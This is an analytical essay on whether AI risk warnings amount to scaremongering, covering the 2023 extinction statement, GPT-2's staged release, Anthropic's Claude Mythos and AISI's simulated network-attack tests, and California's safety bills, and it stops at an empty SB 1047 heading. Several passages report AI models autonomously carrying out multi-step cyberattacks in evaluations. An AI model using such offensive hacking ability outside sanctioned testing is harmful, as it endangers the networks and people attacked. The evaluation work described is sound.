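# The charge that AI risk warnings are scaremongering, and how risk analysts answer it

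## What the charge of scaremongering says

Scaremongering means spreading fear of a danger by exaggerating it, usually for some gain. Critics often accuse people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) of it. The warnings range from discrimination, crime and military use, which AI systems already make easier, to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The critics do not all mean the same thing by the charge, and several of them disagree on most other questions.

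Dictionaries differ on how much bad faith the word implies. Merriam-Webster, which dates *scaremonger* to 1888, defines it as a person inclined to raise alarms, "especially needlessly", which a sincere but nervous person could do. Dictionary.com defines *scaremongering* more narrowly, as alarming people "as a means of manipulating them". Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines *fearmongering*, a synonym, as "deliberately" spreading frightening stories.

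On the stricter reading, to accuse someone of scaremongering is to claim both that the danger is smaller than they say and that they behaved badly by exaggerating it. An honest warning that turns out to be wrong is therefore not scaremongering. A geologist who reports a one-in-five chance of an eruption and shows the measurements has not scaremongered if no eruption follows, because the forecast gave a four-in-five chance of that outcome. A speaker can also scaremonger about a real danger by exaggerating it.

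*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) applies something like this distinction to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, calls such scenarios fantasies. But he treats Coxon as sincere, defends him against attacks on his character, and finds him credible on what people inside the companies believe.

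### Four claims in one charge

As critics make it against AI warnings, the charge breaks into four claims:

1. Exaggeration: the danger is unreal, or smaller than the warner makes out.
2. Delay: the warning slows development that would benefit the public.
3. Distraction: the warning draws attention away from harms that are happening now.
4. Self-interest: the warning serves the interests of the person who gives it.

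All four claims had prominent advocates in September 2026. President Donald Trump claimed exaggeration when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). His adviser David Sacks was milder, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Trump also makes the claim of delay, arguing that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States in an industry he described as "even bigger than the internet" in The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*.

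Some people on the left and in the industry call the warnings a distraction. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard 2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also used the word "distraction", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry 2026). He suspects self-interest as well, and his remark about AI leaders who talk of doomsday supplied the headline for Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas 2026). In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball holds the industry itself responsible for the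 extinction story.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a firm that sells fire extinguishers warns a school that its wiring is dangerous. The firm gains if the school believes the warning, but the wiring may still be dangerous, and the school would need an electrician to find out. Self-interest is therefore a reason to check a warning rather than reject it outright.

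The people who make the charge can also be suspected of self-interest. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers buy, and ABC News reported that shares slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, earlier made the same point about AI researchers in general, whose careers, funding and stock options depend on nobody obstructing the work. If self-interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit the arguments on both sides.

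The charge that warnings cause delay is in tension with the charge that they distract. Trump counts data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, among the benefits at stake, while Lennard counts them among the harms that talk of extinction helps people to ignore. If a warning did slow their construction, Trump would see a loss and Lennard, presumably, a gain. The charge of delay also depends on the charge of exaggeration, because if the danger is real and large, a delay that averts it may leave the public better off despite the lost time.

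### Hazards, risks and two kinds of mistake

A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A pan of hot oil in a kitchen is a hazard. The risk depends on how often the cook leaves it unattended and whether anyone is asleep upstairs.

People can respond wrongly to a warning in two ways. In a false alarm, they act on the warning although the danger is not real, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector and the family waits outside for the fire brigade. A missed hazard is a real danger that people were warned about but did not act on in time. This happens if the detector goes off because oil is on fire and the family stays in bed, assuming it is toast.

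Adjusting a smoke detector cannot eliminate both missed fires and false alarms. A more sensitive detector catches small fires sooner but also goes off more often for toast, and after enough false alarms somebody takes out the battery. How many false alarms a household should accept depends on the harm each mistake does, and can be worked out with a standard calculation. Scaremongering differs from these false alarms because someone sets off the alarm deliberately for their own gain, like a salesman holding a match under the detector.

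### Risk analysts and the stages of risk governance

Risk analysts estimate how likely harms are and how bad they would be, and advise on what to do about them. They come from toxicology, epidemiology, engineering, psychology, sociology and political science. Members of the Society for Risk Analysis have published a glossary to try to unify such a varied field.

The wider term "risk governance" covers the institutions and procedures by which a society identifies, assesses, judges, manages and discusses risks. A team led by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn developed a general framework for it, which the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation, published in 2005. IRGC (2017) summarised the framework in revised form.

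The work starts with framing, which IRGC calls pre-assessment. The people involved decide what the problem is, whose problem it is, and whether there are early signs of trouble. The next step is assessment, which has two parts. One is a scientific study of what could go wrong, how often, how badly, and how reliable the estimates are. The other is a study of what the people affected are worried about and why, because their concerns will shape the response whether or not the experts share them.

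The next step is to judge how tolerable the risk is. A risk is acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it. It is tolerable if the benefits justify taking it, provided that someone takes steps to reduce it; IRGC's example is nuclear power. It is intolerable if no such steps would be enough. Management means choosing the measures, carrying them out and checking whether they work. IRGC's current version lists four stages, with communication continuing through all of them, while an older IRGC summary counts communication as a fifth phase.

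IRGC also wants one group to assess a risk and another to decide what to do about it, so that a preference for a particular decision does not influence the estimate.

Regulators handled warnings about North Sea herring badly at first and well later. They ignored early signs that stocks were very low, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. It reopened in 1981. When the same signs returned in 1995, regulators assessed both the stocks and the concerns of the fishermen who stood to lose money, and quickly imposed quotas. By 2003 the herring had recovered without even a temporary closure. Regulators plainly missed a real hazard before 1975, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the 1995 warning was a real hazard or a false alarm, because the fishery did not collapse again.

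The four claims about AI warnings relate to this process in different ways. The claim of exaggeration concerns assessment, and the relevant evidence is evidence about the danger. The claim of delay concerns tolerability, where evaluators weigh a technology's benefits against its risks. The claim of distraction concerns framing, or which problem people should be working on. The claim of self-interest has no stage of its own, but IRGC tells evaluators to ask whether anyone has reasons for wanting a particular outcome, and it lists experts' hidden agendas among the ways an evaluation can fail. A critic may therefore fairly raise a warner's motives, but doing so does not answer the warner's estimate of likelihood.

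Assessment often ends in doubt. For such cases governments have the precautionary principle, which holds that measures against serious harm need not wait for full scientific certainty. In a well-known version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

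Principle 15 is a modest rule. It applies only to possible environmental damage that is serious or irreversible, and the measures have to be worth their cost. The cost condition is a form of proportionality, the requirement that a precaution cost no more than the size and likelihood of the danger justify. Principle 15 also doesn't settle the burden of proof, which is the question of who must produce evidence, those who say a technology is dangerous or those who say it is safe. Yampolskiy puts that burden on developers. Someone who accepted the Rio wording and extended it to AI could still reject Yampolskiy's view and hold that a pause in AI development would cost too much, but could not treat scientific uncertainty as a sufficient reason to delay precautions.

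### Two earlier surveys of the objections

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, knew of no earlier taxonomy of objections to AI risk when he published his survey in 2021. He sorts the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety work, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Many of the technical objections are versions of the charge of exaggeration, for instance that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is impossible, or that somebody can always switch the machine off. The charge of distraction appears under priorities, as the view that algorithmic bias and unemployment should come before machines that do not yet exist. He files the complaint that safety work slows research under bias, along with the advice to keep quiet to avoid losing funding, and so treats an argument about the drawbacks of safety work as a symptom of bias.

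Yampolskiy openly sides with those who warn of AI risk, and writes of his own position, "This is not fear mongering." He lists the critics' insults, including "technopanic" and "fearmongers", calls those who reject all concern "deniers", and compares the industry's conflict of interest to that of tobacco and oil companies.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes that every objection they include is mistaken. Their headings include the illusion that there is plenty of time, treating uncertainty as a reason not to worry, and the belief that something else takes priority. Their distinction between denialists, who dismiss the danger, and sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent, is more useful.

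Both surveys discuss an objection from Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of conditions and that the catastrophe won't happen if any one of them fails. This is sound for a single scenario. Ten independent steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent, have a combined probability of about 11 per cent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful, which is true but doesn't reduce the number of steps to extinction. Yampolskiy gives a better reply in the 2021 survey, that there are many routes to a dangerous AI, including deliberate design, so blocking one leaves the rest open. The strength of this reply depends on whether the routes share a step that is likely to fail.

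These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The first objection on Yampolskiy's list is that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away. Marcus, a sceptic writing in 2026, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually but disputes that human extinction would follow.

### The cases and the questions they test

Three disputes over AI and five older ones bear on the four claims. The 2023 statement on extinction, one sentence signed by hundreds of people, drew accusations of distraction and self-promotion, and enough time has passed to check whether attention did move away from present harms. California's AI safety bills, debated between 2024 and 2026, are the place to look for evidence of delay, because a bill's opponents have to name what it would slow down. The September 2026 dispute is the hardest test of how much motive matters, because the people giving the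 warnings included the people building the technology.

The outcomes of the older disputes are better known. Defenders of leaded petrol demanded facts instead of fears, so that dispute can help us examine what happens when the burden of proof rests on those who warn. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, dropped risk estimates because the numbers alarmed people, and their decision can help us examine what an organisation loses by treating a frightening estimate as a publicity problem. The critics have a point about nuclear power, because fear did slow it and the losses from that delay need to be counted.

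Within genetic engineering, the pause that scientists imposed on their own experiments in the 1970s can be compared with the long delay of Golden Rice, a crop designed to supply vitamin A. The year-2000 computer bug and the damage to the ozone layer raise the prevention paradox, in which a warning that leads to successful prevention looks mistaken afterwards. This raises the question of how to tell such a warning from a false alarm. None of the eight cases can show how often warnings turn out to be false, because that would take a count of past alarms.

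## The 2023 extinction statement: charges of distraction and self-promotion

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and ranking that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI models. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also includes philosophers, climate scientists, pandemic researchers and a former president of Estonia, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

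The sentence was meant to show who was worried. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people in the field had such concerns in private. The statement gave no probability of extinction, did not explain how extinction might happen and proposed no policy. Its weight therefore depended on who had signed it, and critics asked what the signatories stood to gain.

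In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published in June 2023 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute that promotes innovation, David Moschella wrote that the alarmists had "yet to provide compelling evidence". He had at first assumed that the experts saw something he did not, but in their interviews he heard only familiar worries, such as faked videos and students using AI to write their essays. He also rejected the statement's comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war, because nobody wants a virus, whereas people want to use AI, and because AI is not mainly a military technology. He thought climate change was a better comparison, since fossil fuels are also useful and their harms also build up slowly, and he recommended a similarly gradual response.

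Moschella was right that the sentence offered no evidence and that famous signatures are a poor substitute. But his own case against extinction is nearly as brief. He wrote that machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", and that the idea of AI turning on people belongs to science fiction. These are also forecasts, and he supports them no better than the signatories supported theirs. His preferred comparison also weakens his case, because a gradual response to a danger that builds slowly can come too late.

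### The argument that extinction talk distracts

Most of the other critics said the statement was a distraction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that hypothetical dangers draw the public and regulators away from "the concrete harms of AI today". Baker's examples included discriminatory algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. In June the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called the talk "fearmongering".

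The argument has three steps:

1. Politicians, journalists and the public can attend to only so many problems with AI at once.
2. Extinction is more dramatic than, say, a program that wrongly rejects job applicants, so it takes up attention that the program would otherwise get.
3. Laws and budgets follow attention, so the harms that are already happening go unregulated.

People with very different interests have made some version of this charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry; Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute; and Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which would have had to comply with any new rules on advanced models.

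By 2026 the critics were placing more weight on what companies gain from the distraction. Emily Bender, a faculty associate of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, paraphrased the companies' message as "look over here", away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to the lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard, writing in The Intercept after several chief executives had called for a slowdown that September, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She rightly treats the convenience of such talk as a separate matter from the executives' sincerity, since an honest warning can also crowd out other subjects.

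Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most detailed case for the third step in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch. He points out that neither a 2016 United States government document nor a 2021 European Commission one listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

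This sequence suggests a causal link but doesn't establish one. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, between the earlier documents and the speech, and would have changed what politicians thought AI could do even if nobody had signed anything. Kayser-Bril also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out the non-profit that wrote it and the academics who signed it.

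Swoboda and colleagues looked for the effects the distraction argument predicts and mostly did not find them. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it kept their funding. The researchers concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

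One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper needs the same scrutiny as its targets. Its examples show that governments did not stop addressing present harms, but not whether they would have done more if no one had raised the subject of extinction.

Hendrycks denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. He said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, but also reckless to ignore them. That is a reasonable policy, although people who are urged to attend to both problems may still attend to only one.

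### Experiments on public concern

The second step is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

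Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the change in the average rating among people who had read the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Scale | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
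| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines frightened people a little about extinction. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. In the first two experiments, two of those three ratings rose instead, although only the rise for capability was statistically significant.

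The rated impact of present harms did fall by 0.42 points, which only just missed statistical significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The published P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June result, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. In June, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

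These experiments are a limited test of the whole argument. Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants can also express worry about two dangers at once, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which to hold a hearing on. Hoes was also cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

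Later work has left open whether AI risk warnings distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to whether the warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. As a counterargument, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

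*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. If this is right, extinction competes poorly for the public's attention, which further weakens the second step of the argument. Politicians may respond differently from the public, as von der Leyen's speech suggests. But the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

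A direct test of the third step would count hearings, budgets and enforcement cases before and after May 2023, and estimate what they would have been without the statement. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Swoboda and colleagues attempt that.

### The argument that danger sells

Critics think AI companies profit from their warnings. On this view, calling a product dangerously powerful makes some people want it banned, but it also attracts customers and investors, who take the warning as a sign of the product's capability. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories of the 2023 statement to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he has no intention of starting, though he added that most of them meant well. Bender calls the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

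Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card recounts an alarming episode from testing but leaves out the prompts and interventions people used to help the model along. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that a frightening one may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". Whatever the motive, omitting the human help exaggerates what the model could do.

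The commercial logic is less simple than the argument implies, because fear attracts some buyers and repels others. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described such talk as effective for raising money and a "scary pitch to consumers". Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. But only 26 per cent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. A company that wanted only to sell its products might prefer to keep quiet about extinction, as tobacco companies did about cancer. AI companies have instead spoken about it publicly. Kayser-Bril regards this as a cunning new strategy, while Swoboda and colleagues regard it as a reason to doubt that there is a strategy at all. The fact that executives issue warnings fits either reading, so it is more useful to look at particular warnings and what happened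 after them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word in a text, which lets them write. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but released a version about 8 per cent of the full size.

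OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. The announcement also invited readers to apply for jobs, so the company had a use for the publicity. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether the decision was correct, but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

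The company then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. OpenAI reported at the time that researchers at Cornell University had found that people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". *How to Share Dangerous AI* records that five other groups had reproduced the complete model by the time of OpenAI's August report.

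The alarm was probably false for GPT-2 itself. Smaller versions were freely available, and no wave of abuse followed the full release to justify the delay. The absence of misuse during those nine months is weak evidence about the largest version, because the public could not get it from OpenAI for most of that time, and the company admitted that it could not see every threat.

OpenAI and people who helped write its 2019 GPT-2 announcement have since disagreed about how to describe the episode. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped write the announcement, accused his former employer of "rewriting history". Jack Clark, who also helped write it, compared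 the warning to a trade that is right about the direction of a market and wrong about the timing, in an essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, which would have been alarming if the full model had been as dangerous as some readers of the announcement feared.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Clark and Dario Amodei, who also helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later moved to Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive. In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, warning that it could find and exploit software flaws so well that a general release would endanger the public. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first.

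The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and listed prices for use beyond that. The partners were therefore also potential customers, and other large companies could see from the announcement that these firms thought the model worth having.

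Independent commentators disagreed about Project Glasswing. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in a post on the day of the announcement, titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he dismissed the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models as "just not true", and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He gave no figures of his own, and as a reader replied beneath the post, someone without the data to confirm the claim can't refute it either.

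Some of the data came from outside the company. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports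 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of AISI's projected trend, so Anthropic's lead was not large.

Reviewers have only partly confirmed Anthropic's claims about the flaws that Mythos found. In an update of 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but that only 62.4 per cent deserved the high or critical rating. Developers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

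Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest. He counted 26,153 findings, of which developers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity still considers AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

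The low number of repairs is poor evidence of hype, because unrepaired flaws are still real and Anthropic reported that overworked volunteers had asked it to slow down. The severity ratings are better evidence, because the maintainers know their software and had no reason to exaggerate the model's findings. The ratings suggest that Mythos found many serious flaws, but fewer than it reported. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details, since publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, but this also keeps outsiders from checking most of the total.

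### What follows from a warner's interest

Risk analysts do consider motives. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), a Cambridge philosopher's reply to the *Nature* editorial, treats attacks on a warner's character as noise that a good procedure filters out, "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". If the only evidence for a danger is one person's word, that person's interests affect how much the word should be trusted. Those interests matter much less once someone who doesn't share them has examined the danger.

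For Mythos, outsiders could do much of that work. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI found that the model, once given access, could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. Its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests also could not show whether a restricted release was the right response to that ability, or whether Anthropic also wanted the publicity.

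The extinction statement is harder to check, because no institute can test the risk of human extinction in a trial. The signatories' credibility therefore matters more, and it varies. Altman and Amodei had companies to promote. Hinton had left Google that month and said his main reason was to be free to criticise it, and many of the academics had nothing to sell. The charge of self-promotion is much weaker against them, although academics may also enjoy attention.

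Price mainly objects that *Nature*'s editors needed far more certainty to dismiss the danger than the signatories needed to raise it. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny". Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. Researchers can dispute that figure, since it is a judgement rather than a measurement. But it came from a survey of the field, so showing that a few chief executives profit from fear would not be enough to discredit it.

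## California's AI safety bills: the claim that warnings slow development

OpenAI voluntarily held back GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos. Critics of AI warnings worry more about delays governments impose on everyone once the public is frightened. Two California bills are a good place to look for such delays. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter one, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

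### From fear to lost lives

A full version of the argument comes from Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer from the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that promotes new technology. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four steps:

1. Dramatic warnings make the public more afraid of AI.
2. Frightened voters press politicians to act, and politicians write rules against whichever harm people fear most, even if it is not the likeliest.
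3. The rules make AI products slower and more expensive to develop, so companies release them late, release them elsewhere or drop them.
4. Some of those products would have saved lives or raised incomes, so the delay leaves people poorer, sicker or dead.

The people harmed by delaying a technology are hard to identify. Suppose a program that reads medical scans would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a safety rule holds it back for two years. About 2,000 people die who might have lived, but their families don't blame the rule, because nobody knows which patients the program would have saved. If hospitals had used the program and ten patients had died of its mistakes, newspapers would have named them. A politician who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay even a technology that does far more good than harm.

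The investor Marc Andreessen accuses people who oppose unrestricted AI development of having blood on their hands, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, which calls his manifesto "unhinged". But delay can also save lives, as when a regulator holds up a poisonous drug.

Polls partly support the first step. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite two Monmouth University polls in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023. But the second poll came out in February 2023, before that spring's open letters on existential risk, so the letters can't explain the rise. In Pew Research Center surveys taken before and after the letters, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months,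 and some may have been reacting to the product rather than to the warnings.

For the second step, the primer cites the number of AI bills introduced by state legislators, which was over 90 by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. But bills are easy to introduce, and the primer concedes that most governments had not adopted the extreme controls it describes. Its clearest example of a government taking a product away is Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 because of privacy concerns rather than extinction risk.

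Some people who issue warnings do want to delay AI development. The primer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on aligning AI with human values, who called for an end to all large training runs. It also quotes the investor Ian Hogarth, who wanted governments to confine the most advanced work to a secure "island". The British government then put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat his appointment as a sign of how far such ideas had spread. But the taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which tests models and does not stop anyone from building them.

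Driverless taxis illustrate the fourth step. City Journal reported in February 2026 that Waymo's cars were up to 96 per cent less likely than similar human-driven ones to be in crashes that injure people, and blamed fear for the New York governor's retreat from allowing them. If the figure is even roughly right, keeping such cars off the road means more injuries. But City Journal also noted that a drivers' group backed by Uber had cheered the decision. Drivers who stand to lose their jobs would have reason to oppose even a perfectly safe car, so the example is better evidence that delay does harm than that AI warnings cause delay.

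### Technopanics

The word "technopanic" adapts the idea of a moral panic, which the British sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972. In a moral panic, editors, politicians and experts come to treat a person, group or event as a threat to society's values. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applied the idea to intense reactions against new media and technologies, especially those that young people use.

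Thierer says technopanics depend on threat inflation, a term he takes from political scientists who study foreign policy. They define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". This definition is useful because it requires somebody to estimate the danger before anyone can say that a warner inflated it.

Panics can also grow without a leader. Researchers get grants more easily when they study something seen as a problem, journalists report the most alarming results because those sell, and politicians promise to act. Each group then takes the others' interest as further evidence of danger. Thierer thinks such cycles do harm even if they pass quickly, because people stop believing warnings, overlook more serious risks and accept controls on information. He prefers education and gradual adaptation to rules written in advance. *How Anti-AI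 Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests a more deliberate effort to spread alarm. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of surveying the public to find which messages turn people against AI. Such surveys show that campaigners want to persuade people, but not that the messages are false.

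Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that the cycle of panics over new technology "slows down the policy interventions necessary" to make technology benefit society. She begins with a paediatrician who wrote in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears later arose about television, games and social media. Each time, politicians asked scientists for answers, the scientists started almost from nothing, and their results came too late to guide policy. Critics of AI warnings may find Orben's conclusion less welcome, because it implies that panic can hold up useful rules as well as produce bad ones.

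Most of these examples concern what children do in their spare time, which makes them a doubtful guide to weapons or cyberattacks. Such lists also leave out fears that came true, because people stop calling a fear a panic once it does. This weakens the argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which counts fear of AI as the newest of many panics and says that every one of them was mistaken.

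### What SB 1047 required

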